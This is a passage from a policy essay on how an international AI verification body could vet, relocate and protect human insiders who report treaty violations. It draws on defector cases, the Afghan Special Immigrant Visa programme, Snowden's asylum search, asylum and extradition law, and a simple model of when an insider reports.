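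The CIA cleared Nosenko in 1968 and later employed him as a consultant. Heuer's *Nosenko*, a 1987 article in the agency's internal journal, compared the methods each side had used and concluded that Nosenko was genuine. According to The Washington Times (2007), Heuer credited him with identifying or giving leads to some 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners in whom the KGB had taken an interest. A state would rarely sacrifice that much to make one false defector convincing. Tennent Bagley, a CIA officer who had handled Nosenko, still argued decades later that the KGB had sent him, but most of the evidence supports Heuer's conclusion.

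Clearing Nosenko may also have done harm. An introduction to a reprint of Heuer's article suggests that the outcome contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow. After an embarrassing mistake, an organization may become careless about making the opposite mistake.

A verification body would have no prison, but it could do something similar to imprisoning Irena by leaving her family in temporary flats for years while its staff argued about whether she was genuine. It should set a deadline of perhaps six months, after which an outside reviewer would decide on the available evidence. If doubts remained, the family could have an ordinary residence permit while Irena stayed away from the body's work and from other insiders. If the suspicion was wrong, she would lose her career at the inspectorate, which is much better than losing her freedom.

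### Protecting people for their danger or for their information

American law mostly bases eligibility on the value of a person's information. Section 7 depends on national security and intelligence needs, and the S visa depends on usefulness to a case, though informants in terrorism cases must also be in danger. Decisions under refugee law and by the International Criminal Court's protection unit are instead based first on the threat to the person.

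If residence depends on the value of the information, as it did in the American offer to Iraq's scientists, an applicant gains by making the story more alarming. The World's *Curveball's intelligence* (2013) reports that asylum seekers in Germany could get to the front of the line by offering important intelligence. The same incentive can lead honest people to exaggerate in milder ways. Irena might claim to be certain that the fourth site belongs to the run when she only suspects it, because her children's future depends on her sounding useful.

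Relocating people based on the danger they face gives them a reason to invent threats instead of information. Bob Drogin, a journalist who wrote a book about Curveball, says in Harper's *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (2007) that German officials told him every Iraqi lied to get asylum. But a made-up threat mostly affects one family's application, while a made-up laboratory can send inspectors to the wrong country or help start a war. Some applicants might also put themselves in real danger by publicly accusing their government of something they invented. The body could then have to help them even if it didn't believe them, because non-refoulement also applies to people who have lied.

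The danger a person faces is therefore the better basis for relocation, combined with a basic check that they had the access they claim. Neither the allowance nor the residence should depend on what inspectors find. Someone who lies deliberately could lose the allowance, but should not be sent back to torture. Inspectors would still have to judge the value of the information when deciding which building to visit first.

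An intelligence service would find this rule hard to adopt. The CIA has little reason to use four of its Section 7 places for a family whose evidence shows that a rival is complying with the agreement. A verification body that wants such evidence will need relocation places that no intelligence service controls.

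## Afghan and Iraqi interpreters: what happened to a written promise of visas

The United States has created many relocation places that no intelligence service controls. It offers Special Immigrant Visas (SIVs) to Iraqis and Afghans who worked with American forces and diplomats, and the law sets the conditions, the number of places and a time limit for decisions. According to *The Unfinished Mission* (VanDiver, 2026), a report from the American advocacy group AfghanEvac, about 160,000 Afghans, including relatives, had received an SIV by the end of January 2026. But the government issued only three Afghan SIVs between the start of that month and mid-November.

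### Who qualifies, and the steps to a visa

Congress created a small visa programme for translators and interpreters in 2006. Later laws extended eligibility to other employees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi and Afghan Special Immigrant Visa Programs* (2025) explains. The Iraqi programme rests mainly on the Refugee Crisis in Iraq Act of 2007, and the Afghan one on the Afghan Allies Protection Act of 2009. Drivers, guards and engineers can also qualify.

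To qualify for the visa, an Afghan must have worked for the US government or the NATO-led force for at least a year between October 2001 and December 2024, according to AfghanEvac (2026). The applicant also needs evidence of "faithful and valuable service" and must face a serious threat because of that service. Applicants don't have to supply intelligence or help a prosecutor. The visa gives the worker, spouse and children permanent residence on arrival, which the Russian doping informants still lacked after about ten years.

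The Afghan law at first allowed 1,500 visas a year for *principal applicants*, the people who did the work, and unused places carried over. Congress later replaced the yearly limit with a running total, now 50,500 principal applicants, counted from December 2014. Relatives do not count towards either limit, though they do count towards the 100 people a year the CIA can bring in. The Iraqi programme has had 2,500 places since January 2014 and closed to new applicants in September 2014.

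An applicant first sends proof of employment and a recommendation to the State Department. An official acting for the American ambassador then decides whether the person qualifies, a step known as *chief of mission approval*. Approved applicants then apply for the visa, attend an interview and go through security checks. The embassy in Kabul closed in August 2021, so Afghans have to reach an American embassy in another country for the interview.

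### Nine months in law, years in practice

The Afghan programme barely worked at first. In the 2011 fiscal year the United States issued 31 visas, only three of them to principal applicants, according to VanDiver. VanDiver, who runs AfghanEvac, wants the programme restarted, but he takes his figures mainly from government records.

In 2013 Congress told the government to complete the steps under its control in each visa application within nine months, except in cases with unusual security risks. Five applicants sued in 2018 on behalf of everyone who had waited longer. The average wait in this group was five years, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Afghan and Iraqi Allies v. Rubio*. The court found the delay unreasonable in 2019, and in 2020 it approved a plan that set a deadline for each step. In June 2020 the State Department's inspector general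 reported that staffing had stayed roughly constant since 2016 while applications had grown, and that the post of senior coordinator had been vacant since January 2017.

After Kabul fell, new cases rose by 443%. The government asked the court to end its supervision because circumstances had changed. The judge refused but allowed changes to the plan, and an appeals court upheld her decision in 2024.

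The average processing time was 1,191 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to VanDiver, and 931 days in the next quarter, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Posting of the Afghan Special Immigrant Visa (SIV)*. Both are more than three times as long as nine months, or about 270 days. The 931-day figure covers different applicants at different steps, so it does not track one person's case. It also includes time spent waiting for applicants to send papers or reach an embassy. The averages listed for the steps add up to 825 days, and the State Department does not explain the other 106. The slowest step is chief of mission approval, at 506 days.

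Many people still arrived despite these delays. In the 2024 fiscal year the government issued 33,119 Afghan visas, the most ever. AfghanEvac's *The Afghan SIV Program* (2026) counts 77,232 since September 2021, of which 17,473 went to principals and the rest to their families. In VanDiver's account, the main change after 2021 was in organization. An operation called Enduring Welcome, which had its own coordinator and budget, flew people out of Kabul to places where American officials could finish their cases. It needed no new kind of visa. The government could evidently relocate tens of thousands of people a year when it wanted to, although most of them waited far longer than the law intended.

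### How the visas stopped

On 26 January 2025 the State Department paused all relocation flights from Kabul, so applicants had to reach a third country on their own. That spring it cut 30% of the staff in the unit that handles chief of mission approval. In June President Trump barred most Afghans from entering the country but exempted Special Immigrant Visa (SIV) holders.

In November 2025 police arrested an Afghan man for shooting two National Guard members in Washington, one of whom died. He had arrived in the 2021 evacuation without an SIV. The government then stopped issuing visas to Afghans and suspended decisions on their applications. In December Trump removed the exemption for SIV holders, effective 1 January 2026. The deadline for new applications passed on 31 December, and in February Congress approved a spending package with no new visas for the programme (Reason, *Special Immigrant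 Visa Program Needs Resuscitation, but It's Not Dead Yet*, 2026).

Republican senators argued at a January hearing that the government had not properly vetted tens of thousands of evacuees (Stars and Stripes, 2026). VanDiver replies that the most rigorous published review found 55 evacuees who matched names on a terrorist watchlist, and that 46 of them had been removed from the list by mid-2024. That is a low number, but a watchlist match cannot predict who will turn violent years later. The review also covered people who left in a hurried airlift, so neither side can use it to judge the slower SIV checks.

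On 6 February Judge Tanya Chutkan ruled that the suspension of decisions was unlawful. She held that the law lets officials take longer over an individual high-risk case but does not let them stop work on a whole nationality indefinitely. Her order covered the steps before a visa is issued. The applicants had not asked her to make the government issue visas, so she did not decide whether the entry ban allowed it to refuse them.

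The government therefore had to process applications that it could still reject. From January to March 2026, consular officers interviewed 1,849 Afghans, and the State Department issued three visas, one to a principal applicant and two to relatives. AfghanEvac complained that applicants were crossing borders to attend interviews without anyone telling them they would probably be refused, according to Middle East Eye's *US resumes processing Afghan visas that will result in denials*. In May the judge ordered the government to warn them, Lotshaw (2026) reported in *DC Judge Says Gov't Must Tell Afghans About Visa Relief Limits*.

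Other rulings have helped less than their headlines suggested. In August a New York judge struck down a separate policy that had suspended immigrant visas for 75 countries, including Afghanistan, but the entry ban remained in force, according to Khaama Press' *AfghanEvac Says US Court Ruling Does Not Reopen Entry for Afghan Applicants*. A Virginia judge ordered the government to admit the families of five Afghans who had fought for the United States despite the ban, according to Law360's *Afghan Families Must Be Admitted Into US Despite Trump Ban*. A family can thus sometimes get past the ban by going to court, but it needs a lawyer and a case of its own.

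### The position in November 2026

On 17 November, when AfghanEvac last updated its count, the programme still existed in law and the total for the year was still three visas. The government has appealed against the court's deadlines and wants to end the applicants' status as a group. The appeals judges heard the case on 6 November and seemed unsure about removing that status, according to *DC Circ. Mulls Whether Gov't Can Drag Feet On Afghan Visas* (Dreid, 2026). They had not published a ruling by mid-November.

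Published figures for the backlog differ widely, mostly because they count different people.

| Date | Number | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 178,110 | People with chief of mission approval but no visa: 33,883 principals and 144,227 relatives | AfghanEvac |
| 31 December 2025 | 51,122 | Principals awaiting chief of mission approval | AfghanEvac |
| 31 March 2026 | 66,126 | Principals awaiting chief of mission approval | State Department |
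| 31 March 2026 | 62,043 | Principals who had sent only some of their documents | State Department |
| 31 March 2026 | 78,896 | People awaiting an interview date: 15,522 principals and 63,374 relatives | State Department |

The number awaiting approval rose by about 15,000 in three months because applicants rushed to meet the December deadline. In October a report by Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee put the total at roughly 155,000 people, including approved applicants, those under review and their families. That is lower than AfghanEvac's figure for approved cases alone, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of the group.

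Lifting the ban would not clear the backlog. Only 5,978 visas for principal applicants remained at the end of March, enough for about one in six of those approved by August 2025. The State Department told Congress in 2024 that it would need 35,000 to 40,000 more.

More than a thousand Afghans are stranded at Camp As Sayliyah, a base in Qatar where the State Department flew them for final checks before they travelled on to the United States. Some were SIV applicants and others had applied as refugees. The administration then suspended refugee admissions and later considered sending people from the camp to Congo, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Might Send Afghan Refugees to Danger in Congo* (2026). *Afghan allies get 9-month reprieve* (Tubman, 2026) reported that on 30 September, a day before the camp was due to close, the government agreed to keep it open for nine more months.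 On 15 November 1,033 people were still there, and only five had reached the United States since October 2025. In 2003, officials worried that Iraqi scientists could be left in Cyprus in a similar way.

Afghans who had already entered on an SIV kept their permanent residence. More than 8,000 others in the United States had only Temporary Protected Status, which the government ended in July 2025 (Scripps News, *Veterans and Afghan allies march on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In November 2026 the authorities planned to fly 150 Afghans to Pakistan and on to Afghanistan. Court orders had so far prevented the flight, but the longer-lasting order protected only five people (Furlong, *Amid Ongoing Battle Over Afghan Deportations, US Legislators Push Law Granting Protection*, 2026). The legal status a host state grants an AI insider may matter as much as whether it lets her in.

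### What happened to people who waited

There is plenty of evidence that former employees were in danger, but much less about how many people the delays killed. No One Left Behind, an American charity that helps interpreters, estimated in 2021 that attackers had killed more than 300 interpreters or relatives since 2014. The estimate relies on reports from families and colleagues. It does not show how many of the dead had applied for visas, or how many would have left in time if officials had met the nine-month target.

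The UN mission in Afghanistan used a stricter method, checking each report before including it. It documented at least 218 extrajudicial killings of the former Afghan government's officials and soldiers between August 2021 and June 2023, despite the Taliban's promise of an amnesty. The true number is likely to be higher, because many witnesses were probably too frightened to talk. But only some of the people killed would have qualified for an SIV.

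Individual accounts are vivid but hard to generalize from. Mohammed Karaghool led a reconnaissance team in the Iraqi special forces and translated for American soldiers on night raids. He describes in *We both swore the same oath. Afghan allies are still waiting* (Marcellus and Karaghool, 2026) how officers aligned with Iranian-backed militias kidnapped him in 2013, kept him in an underground cage for fifteen months and tortured him. He left prison in 2016 and later reached the United States after waiting two and a half years for a visa. Because his imprisonment came before that wait, it is evidence of the danger he faced but not of harm caused by the delay.

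### The British spreadsheet

Britain ran its own relocation scheme for Afghans who had worked with its forces. In February 2022 someone working for the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to contacts outside the government who were helping to check applications. The spreadsheet held details of around 18,700 applicants, and some entries identified relatives, but the sender believed it contained only about 150 entries.

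The ministry discovered the leak only in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. It asked the High Court for an injunction, and a judge banned the press from reporting the leak or the ban itself. The government set up a secret route to bring the people at highest risk to Britain. By the time the court lifted the ban in July 2025, about 4,500 people had arrived or were on their way, at a cost of roughly £400 million.

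For nearly two years, most people on the list did not know that they should move house or change their phone numbers. The government reasoned that publicity might prompt the Taliban to look for the list. This concern was serious at first but weakened over time. A 2025 review by Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official, concluded that being on the list was unlikely on its own to make someone a target, partly because the Taliban already had other records.

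Some of those affected disagree. Refugee Legal Support, a British charity, and university researchers surveyed Afghans for a parliamentary inquiry later that year. Of 231 people whom the ministry had told about the leak, 49 said it had led to the killing of a relative or colleague. But the respondents could rarely know how the killers had chosen their victims, and a survey that reaches people through a support organization may attract those who have suffered most.

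A verification body would hold far fewer names, but each would be easier to exploit if leaked. The leaked British list included applicants whom the government had turned down, and a leak from an AI body would likewise expose people who had asked for help and never moved. With ten households a year, the body could keep each case in a separate numbered file instead of a single spreadsheet, and store the key linking numbers to names elsewhere. It should also promise applicants, before any leak occurs, that it will warn them within days, because embarrassment would give its officials a reason to delay.

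### Which problems would reach a scheme for a few insiders

Proving employment would be difficult in a programme of any size. From January to March 2026 the State Department refused or revoked approval for 2,097 principal applicants and sent 175 people instructions for the next stage, which suggests that roughly nine in ten decisions were refusals or revocations. Most decisions that quarter concerned applicants in the two lowest priority groups, so the rate is not typical of the programme's history. Common reasons for refusal include a missing document, too little evidence of a qualifying job, and the lack of a good recommendation. An interpreter may have trouble finding a former supervisor to provide that recommendation. Irena could easily find her supervisor, but asking him would reveal that she had reported. The verification body would have to confirm her job in other ways, and the host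 state would have to accept its word.

Security checks can also be slow when there are very few applicants. In the Iraqi programme, only four principal applicants and one relative were still in checks at the end of March 2026, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Posting of the Iraqi Special Immigrant Visa (SIV)*. IRAP (2026), the legal-aid group representing the applicants, cites a broader government figure of up to 373 people in June, still far smaller than the Afghan backlog. Yet the 27 cases that finished their checks in the quarter ending in March had taken 872 days on average. Twelve recent cases averaged 81 days, so the other fifteen averaged about 1,500 days, or four years.

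So most new cases may take a few months while a few take years, and an engineer from a rival state's AI industry could easily be among the slow ones. The State Department says it cannot make other agencies finish their checks by a set date, and an international body would have even less influence over them. The agreement should therefore require host states to give the family somewhere safe to live while the checks continue.

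The limits on visas matter mainly because so many people applied. A programme with tens of thousands of approved principal applicants can run out of places, but one that relocates ten households a year should not, provided Congress or another legislature does not let it expire. A small caseload would also need few staff. Two or three experienced officers could handle the AI cases, although losing one of them would be serious.

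A small scheme would have no such advantage against a political reversal. The entry ban applies to Afghans by nationality, so it would have stopped ten families as completely as it stopped tens of thousands. Iraqis, whom the ban does not cover, received five SIVs in the same quarter that Afghans received three, although officers interviewed only 25 Iraqis. AI insiders would often come from countries that a host government distrusts, and they might have no one to campaign for them as American veterans have for the interpreters.

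Issuing the visa early is probably the most useful protection against a reversal. According to AfghanEvac, Afghans who already had valid visas in their passports could still travel after the ban began. A host state could approve Irena's family before she reports and issue their visas as soon as they reach a safe consulate. The agreement should also say that the duty to admit her applies despite any general ban on her nationality. The American law gave applicants a right to a prompt decision, which the courts have enforced, but most applicants still cannot make the government admit them.

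## Which states would accept an insider from a rival power

Irena's family could get an early visa only from a government willing to anger hers. The best-documented test of that willingness came in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about American surveillance. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow on 23 June, intending to continue to Latin America. The United States had cancelled his passport, and he spent the next 39 days in the airport's transit zone. He asked at least 27 countries for asylum, according to DW's *Morales offers Snowden asylum*, and WikiLeaks, the group helping him, named 21 of them.

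### How 21 governments answered Snowden

Eight European states, including Norway and Switzerland, told Edward Snowden that he would have to apply for asylum from within their territory. Williams, in *Edward Snowden's asylum requests*, points out that this rule let them avoid making a decision. Seven other states, among them Germany, India and Brazil, refused him outright or in effect. Cuba did not reply, and Ecuador would consider his request only if he reached its territory or one of its embassies. Venezuela and Bolivia offered asylum, Nicaragua offered it "if the circumstances permit", and Russia eventually let him in.

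The territorial rule did constrain governments, but some had more discretion than they used. France said it could sometimes issue a temporary document letting a person travel there to apply, according to SecurityWeek's *Countries’ Reactions to Snowden’s Asylum Request*. Poland's foreign minister wrote that he would not recommend approval even if the request met the formal requirements. Finland made exceptions only for applicants still in their home country, which might have helped someone in Irena's position if she could reach a Finnish embassy unseen.

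The offers of asylum did not include transport. WTVR's *Snowden's asylum options dwindle* (2013) reports that Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, asked whether his country was responsible for getting Snowden there and answered, "It's not logical." Venezuela's president had just left Moscow without him. Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, made his offer after France and other European states closed their airspace to his plane because of a rumour that Snowden was on board. An insider without a passport therefore needs a host that will collect her by a route that avoids her home state's allies.

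President Obama had told several governments that granting Snowden asylum would have consequences, according to Daily Maverick's *Snowden's options narrow as asylum requests spurned*. When Russia admitted him, Obama cancelled a planned meeting with President Putin, a penalty Russia could easily bear. The governments that made offers were mostly on bad terms with Washington already. Cuba was too, but relations had begun to improve, and Williams thought it unlikely to risk that. If a country has started to negotiate with an insider's home state, hostility between the two is therefore a poor guide to whether it will offer refuge.

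### Four kinds of host

| Host state | What it gains | Likely retaliation | How others would receive the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival of the home state | Intelligence, and an embarrassed opponent | Cancelled talks or new sanctions, on top of relations that are already poor | With suspicion, because the home state can call the insider a spy |
| Ally of the home state | Little, unless the violation endangers it too | Pressure over trade, defence or shared intelligence | With most trust, because an ally had reasons to keep quiet |
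| Neutral state | A reputation as a fair place for diplomacy | A trade or diplomatic freeze | With trust, if it has no AI industry that could profit |
| Small state paid to host | Money and the donors' goodwill | Loss of trade or aid, or a better offer from the home state | With some trust, though critics may say the donors bought the testimony |

Snowden's years in Russia show how taking refuge in a rival state affects an informant's reputation. In January 2014 leading members of the congressional intelligence committees suggested that Russian intelligence might have helped him, although NSA and FBI investigations found no evidence of this. That April he asked Putin on live television about mass surveillance, and Putin denied that Russia practised it. Snowden's lawyer admitted that viewers might think the Kremlin had forced Snowden to appear. His disclosures remained credible because journalists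 had the documents and could check them. An insider who could offer only testimony would lose much more credibility.

Germany shows why an ally of the insider's home state is useful but hard to persuade. In May 2014 a committee of its parliament voted unanimously to invite Snowden to testify about NSA surveillance. He would testify only in Berlin, and the government did not bring him there. An AI agreement might make allies more willing, since a dangerous training run could threaten them too. If the treaty required them to accept insiders, they could also tell the home state that they had no choice.

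Neutral states can be punished for much less than sheltering an informant. China froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, although the government does not choose the winner.

Palau, a Pacific country of under 20,000 people, is probably the closest example of a small state paid to host people whom a great power wants back. In 2009 it took in six Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority in western China, whom the United States was releasing from the prison at Guantánamo Bay. China had demanded their return, and the United States would not admit them but paid for their upkeep. Palau had less to fear from Beijing than most countries because it recognizes Taiwan rather than China. It offered only a temporary home, and the men later moved on. Donors can pay a family's costs, as they do for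 some of the International Criminal Court's witnesses, but money alone may secure only a short stay, like the one Cyprus was prepared to offer Iraqi scientists in 2003.

### What the law requires of a host

No general rule of international law obliges a state to admit someone who is still abroad. The American definition of a refugee, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Shameful Effort to Deport Russian Dissenters Fleeing Putin*, requires a person to be outside her own country, as does the 1951 Refugee Convention. Irena is therefore not legally a refugee while she is still in her own country, however much danger she is in.

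An insider's position improves greatly once she reaches another state, because the rule of non-refoulement forbids that state to send her back to persecution. The Refugee Convention makes an exception for people whom the host has reasonable grounds to regard as a danger to its security, and a government might use this against someone it suspects of being a planted informant. The UN Convention against Torture has no such exception. But neither treaty stops the host from sending her to a safe third country, and the host may misjudge whether she would be safe there.

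To gain refugee status, she would also have to show that she fears persecution for one of the reasons the Convention lists, most likely political opinion. In *Klinko v. Canada* (2000), a Canadian appeals court accepted that a Ukrainian businessman had expressed a political opinion by filing a complaint about widespread official corruption. An American appeals court took a similar view that year in *Grava v. INS*, which involved a Filipino customs officer who had exposed corrupt officials. Irena would be accusing a ministry of making a false declaration under a treaty, which is at least as political.

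Irena would have to overcome the objection that she faces an ordinary prosecution for disclosing secrets. She could do so by showing that her trial would be unfair, that the sentence would be excessive, or that the government was really punishing her as an opponent. It would be enough if the government attributed a political opinion to her, even if she had reported only because the computing records were wrong. Members of an AI agreement could remove much of the doubt by promising to treat a good-faith report as a political opinion.

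Extradition is a separate procedure that usually requires a treaty between the two states and conduct that is a crime in both. Many treaties let a state refuse if the offence is political, and courts have traditionally treated treason and espionage as political because they are offences against the state itself. Theft of trade secrets is normally an ordinary crime because it harms a company, so a well-advised government would charge Irena with that. Many treaties also forbid extradition meant to punish someone's opinions, so she could argue that the charge was a pretext, but she would have to persuade a judge.

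She might spend that time in custody. Ecuador recognized Alexander Barankov, a former Belarusian officer who had alleged police corruption, as a refugee. It still detained him in 2010 and 2012 while its national court considered extradition requests from Belarus, where he faced charges of bribery and fraud. The court rejected both requests. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring members to refuse, without first arresting the person, any extradition request based on acts that were part of a protected report, whatever offense the home state alleged.

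### How governments treat exiles now

People who arrive without a sponsor are doing worse than they did in 2022, when many Western governments publicly welcomed Russians who opposed the invasion of Ukraine. The United States removed 222 Russians in 2023 and more than 1,200 in 2025, according to a BBC report that the Argentine newspaper La Nación published in October 2026. The 2025 figure is disputed. The Insider reports an official count of 127, and NPR's *As Trump dismantles asylum programs, Russians and Ukrainians fear for future* cites a government total of more than 600 Russians and Ukrainians over two fiscal years. The highest figure may include people whom officers turned back at the border, but none of the three reports explains the difference.

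There is better evidence that US policy has become harsher. The Insider counts at least four special deportation flights to Moscow in about a year, which gave passengers almost no chance to get off en route and seek refuge elsewhere. The change began before Trump returned to office. According to Euronews (2025), an internal directive from around May 2024 forbade immigration officers to release Russian asylum seekers. Euronews also describes a couple who had entered legally with their son. The United States deported the mother after nearly two years in detention, while the father and the eight-year-old stayed to await a decision.

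Some of those sent back have gone to prison. Leonid Melekhin, an opposition activist, had posted pictures of Putin online with a caption calling him a murderer. After the United States deported him in 2025, a Russian court sentenced him to six years for "justifying terrorism".

Germany approved 29% of Russian asylum claims in 2023 but only 6.8% in the first eleven months of 2025, La Nación reports. Across the European Union, the approval rate fell from 23% in 2024 to about 17% in the first nine months of 2025. Germany deported seven Russians in 2023 and, according to The Moscow Times (2026), 126 in 2025. Russians made up 0.55% of all its deportations that year, and the Moscow Times article argues that Germany is not singling them out. *‘It Still Causes Severe Stress’* (Benson, 2026) reports that Finland nearly deported a Russian man who volunteers with Ukrainian refugees, along with his mother,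 in August 2026.

France, by contrast, has accepted a few people. In February 2026 it gave humanitarian visas to Alexei Ishimov and his wife Nadezhda, Russian opposition activists whom the United States had detained and planned to deport. Ishimov told Smolchenko, in *France grants safe haven to anti-Kremlin couple detained by ICE*, that he had written to more than a hundred countries since May 2025 and that essentially only France had answered. He landed in Paris on 16 February, but Nadezhda could not board her flight from Miami because she had a temporary travel document instead of a passport. Yet a month later Alexei Moskalev, a former political prisoner, and his daughter reached Paris with the same kind of document, The Insider reports. They had spent over a year trying to get German humanitarian visas before Berlin froze the programme in August 2025. A protection unit should therefore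 clear each family's papers with the airline and the border police as well as with the host's foreign ministry.

Guan Heng's case is closer to an AI insider's, because he exposed something his government wanted to hide. In 2020 he secretly filmed detention sites in Xinjiang, where activists say the Chinese authorities have locked up as many as a million people, mostly Uyghurs. He travelled through Hong Kong, Ecuador and the Bahamas, put most of the footage on YouTube, and reached Florida in an inflatable boat in October 2021. Immigration officers detained him in August 2025 during an operation aimed at his housemates. They first wanted to deport him to Uganda, which NextShark's *Chinese whistleblower granted asylum after exposing Xinjiang abuses* describes as having strong ties to Beijing.

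The government dropped that plan in December after public criticism. A judge granted Guan asylum on 28 January 2026, and he left detention on 3 February, according to The Independent's *Chinese national who exposed rights abuses is freed from US detention*. The government had 30 days to appeal, and it is unclear whether it did. The Independent's *Chinese man who secretly filmed Uyghur human rights abuses granted asylum* reports that American judges approved 10% of asylum claims in 2025, compared with 28% from 2010 to 2024.

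Guan had two advantages that Irena would lack. The judge could cite an official American finding that China had committed genocide in Xinjiang, whereas inspectors might not yet have confirmed the fourth site when Irena applied. Guan also had publicity, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation credits for the result in *Whistleblower who exposed Uyghur camps granted asylum* (2026). A family in hiding cannot campaign in public, so the verification body would need the right to give evidence for the family in a closed hearing, and the host's immigration service must be required to consider that evidence.

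### An American insider and a Chinese one

An American who reported an American violation would probably have the worst choice of hosts. The United States has extradition treaties with more than a hundred countries, and courts in allied states usually trust its justice system. Some of the governments that were most sympathetic in 2013 have also changed. Ecuador withdrew asylum from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, in 2019 and let British police arrest him in its London embassy. Bolivia elected a president in 2025 who wanted better relations with Washington. France's visas for the Ishimovs are weak evidence about this problem, because American officials worked with French diplomats on the case and France was taking people whom the United States wanted to remove.

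Russia and China would probably still accept an American. Russia gave Snowden permanent residence in 2020 and citizenship two years later, a more secure status than the Stepanovs have obtained in the United States. But Washington could easily dismiss an accusation about an American data centre if the accuser lived in Beijing.

A Chinese insider would have more options. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland could not extradite a Taiwanese man to China because he would face a real risk of ill-treatment in detention there. The same reasoning would protect most people whose extradition China seeks from the 46 states under the court's jurisdiction. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the United States granted more than half of the Chinese asylum claims it decided in 2024 and rejected about 15%. Even so, an insider could not count on asylum there. *He fled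 China’s crackdown on lawyers for America’s rule of law* (Samson, 2026) reports that Wu Shaoping, a Chinese human rights lawyer who applied for asylum in 2020, was still waiting in July 2026, when he spoke from an American immigration detention centre. A Chinese AI engineer might also arrive while Washington was negotiating with Beijing and wanted to avoid a dispute.

Each power is therefore one of the most likely hosts for the other's insiders, but moving there would damage their credibility the most. The agreement could instead name a group of third states that would receive insiders from both. The United States and China might accept this because each has reason to fear its engineers ending up in the other's laboratories. Keeping the host's name secret, as the International Criminal Court does, would give the host some protection. It would be difficult to find enough states that could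 withstand pressure from both powers. The home state's rival should remain an option for emergencies in which an insider might otherwise be killed or imprisoned, even if some people would then distrust the insider's testimony.

### Pursuit after arrival

Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical attacks on exiles or attempts to seize them by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024. The count covers only cases that became public, so the real total must be higher. It includes killings and abductions, as well as detentions and deportations that host states carried out for the home state. The choice of host matters because a country whose police cooperate closely with Irena's government could hand her over.

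An insider could be attacked even in a state that would never cooperate with their home government. Russians planned a series of killings of Putin's opponents in the West, and the exiled politician Ilya Ponomarev was reportedly among the targets, according to Rzeczpospolita's *USA odsyłają przeciwników Putina do Rosji. Niektórzy kończą na froncie*. A small state with few counter-intelligence officers would struggle to detect such a plot, so a verification body that pays a small host should also pay for training and arrange for larger intelligence services to share warnings.

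Home states can do a lot of harm without touching the exile. Police in China questioned Guan's father three times after the video appeared. In The Independent's *Chinese asylum seeker who exposed rights abuses fights to stay*, Guan said he had cut off nearly all his relatives in China to spare them harassment. When his case became widely known in December 2025, a group of social media accounts began smearing him among Chinese communities abroad, according to Human Rights in China's *The Smear Campaign Against Guan Heng*. An attack on an AI insider's reputation could also damage the inspection, so before her name becomes public, the body should secure evidence that does not depend on her.

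### When the insider carries secrets the host wants

Guan's footage had little commercial value to the United States. An AI engineer, however, may know how to train a better model, and the host state could get the results of years of expensive research by questioning her. Home states would then treat relocation as theft, and sometimes they would be right. They might refuse to join an agreement that allowed it.

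Good behaviour by the insider will not settle this suspicion. Snowden said he took no classified files to Russia, but American officials assumed that Russia and China had obtained them anyway, while admitting they had no proof. Putin said publicly that Snowden could stay only if he stopped leaking material that harmed the United States, but outsiders could not know what Russian officials asked him in private.

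The verification body could reduce the problem by taking custody of the family's computers and documents before they enter the host state. It would seal them, list their contents, and keep anything unrelated to the violation away from the host. The home state could later ask a neutral examiner to check the seals. The host's security service would still need to vet Irena, but it could agree to a list of permitted subjects and let one of the body's staff attend. The list would allow questions about her identity, career and contacts with intelligence services, but not about how her company trains its models.

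These rules cannot cover what she remembers and may choose to share, for example if an AI company in the host state hires her. The agreement could bar her from working for AI developers or military laboratories there for perhaps two years, with the body paying her an allowance during that time. Technical knowledge in AI goes out of date quickly, so a fairly short ban would make what she knows much less valuable. A longer ban would punish her for reporting and might push her to sell what she knew. Placing her in a country with no frontier AI developer would further reduce the temptation, but it would make suitable work harder to find.

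The host might break the rules in secret, and the body would probably learn of it only from Irena. She would hesitate to report the government that controlled her residence permit. She would need a private way to contact the body and a second state already committed to taking the family, so that reporting her host would not leave them without a home again.

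## Whether protection and rewards bring more insiders forward

Arranging both a first and a second host state for every family would cost money and use up diplomatic goodwill. The main benefit would be reports from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. There is fairly good evidence that rewards and protection produce more reports from American employees who risk their jobs. There is very little evidence about people who risk prison, exile or their relatives' safety, and researchers have hardly studied AI employees.

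### When an insider would report

On the simplest view, an insider reports if the good she expects to do, plus any reward, outweighs the loss she expects to suffer. In symbols, she reports if

G + R > p × (L − k × C)

*G* is the expected good of reporting: how much she cares about stopping the violation, multiplied by the chance that her report stops it. *R* is the reward, multiplied by her chance of getting it. *p* is the chance that her government or employer identifies her, and *L* is everything she and her family would then lose if nobody helped them. *C* is the part of that loss that the promised protection would cover if delivered in full. *k* is the credibility of that promise, meaning how likely she thinks the body and the host state are to keep it. The bracket is the loss that protection leaves uncovered.

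Suppose Irena puts her total potential loss at 100 and the expected good of reporting the fourth site at 20. The body offers no reward, but relocation would compensate her for 70 of the 100.

| Situation | Chance of identification | Credibility of the promise | Uncovered loss | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise she trusts | 40% | 90% | 37 | 14.8 | Reports |
| A promise she doubts | 40% | 30% | 79 | 31.6 | Stays silent |
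| The same doubtful promise, with better secrecy | 20% | 30% | 79 | 15.8 | Reports |

The promised protection is the same in the first two rows. At a 40% chance of identification, Irena reports only if she thinks the promise is at least 71% likely to be kept, and an engineer who had read about the Afghan interpreters' visas might well think it less likely than that. In the third row, halving the chance of identification has about the same effect as restoring her trust. A reward could also persuade her to report in the second row, but it would have to be worth nearly 12 to her, more than half as much as the good she hopes to do.

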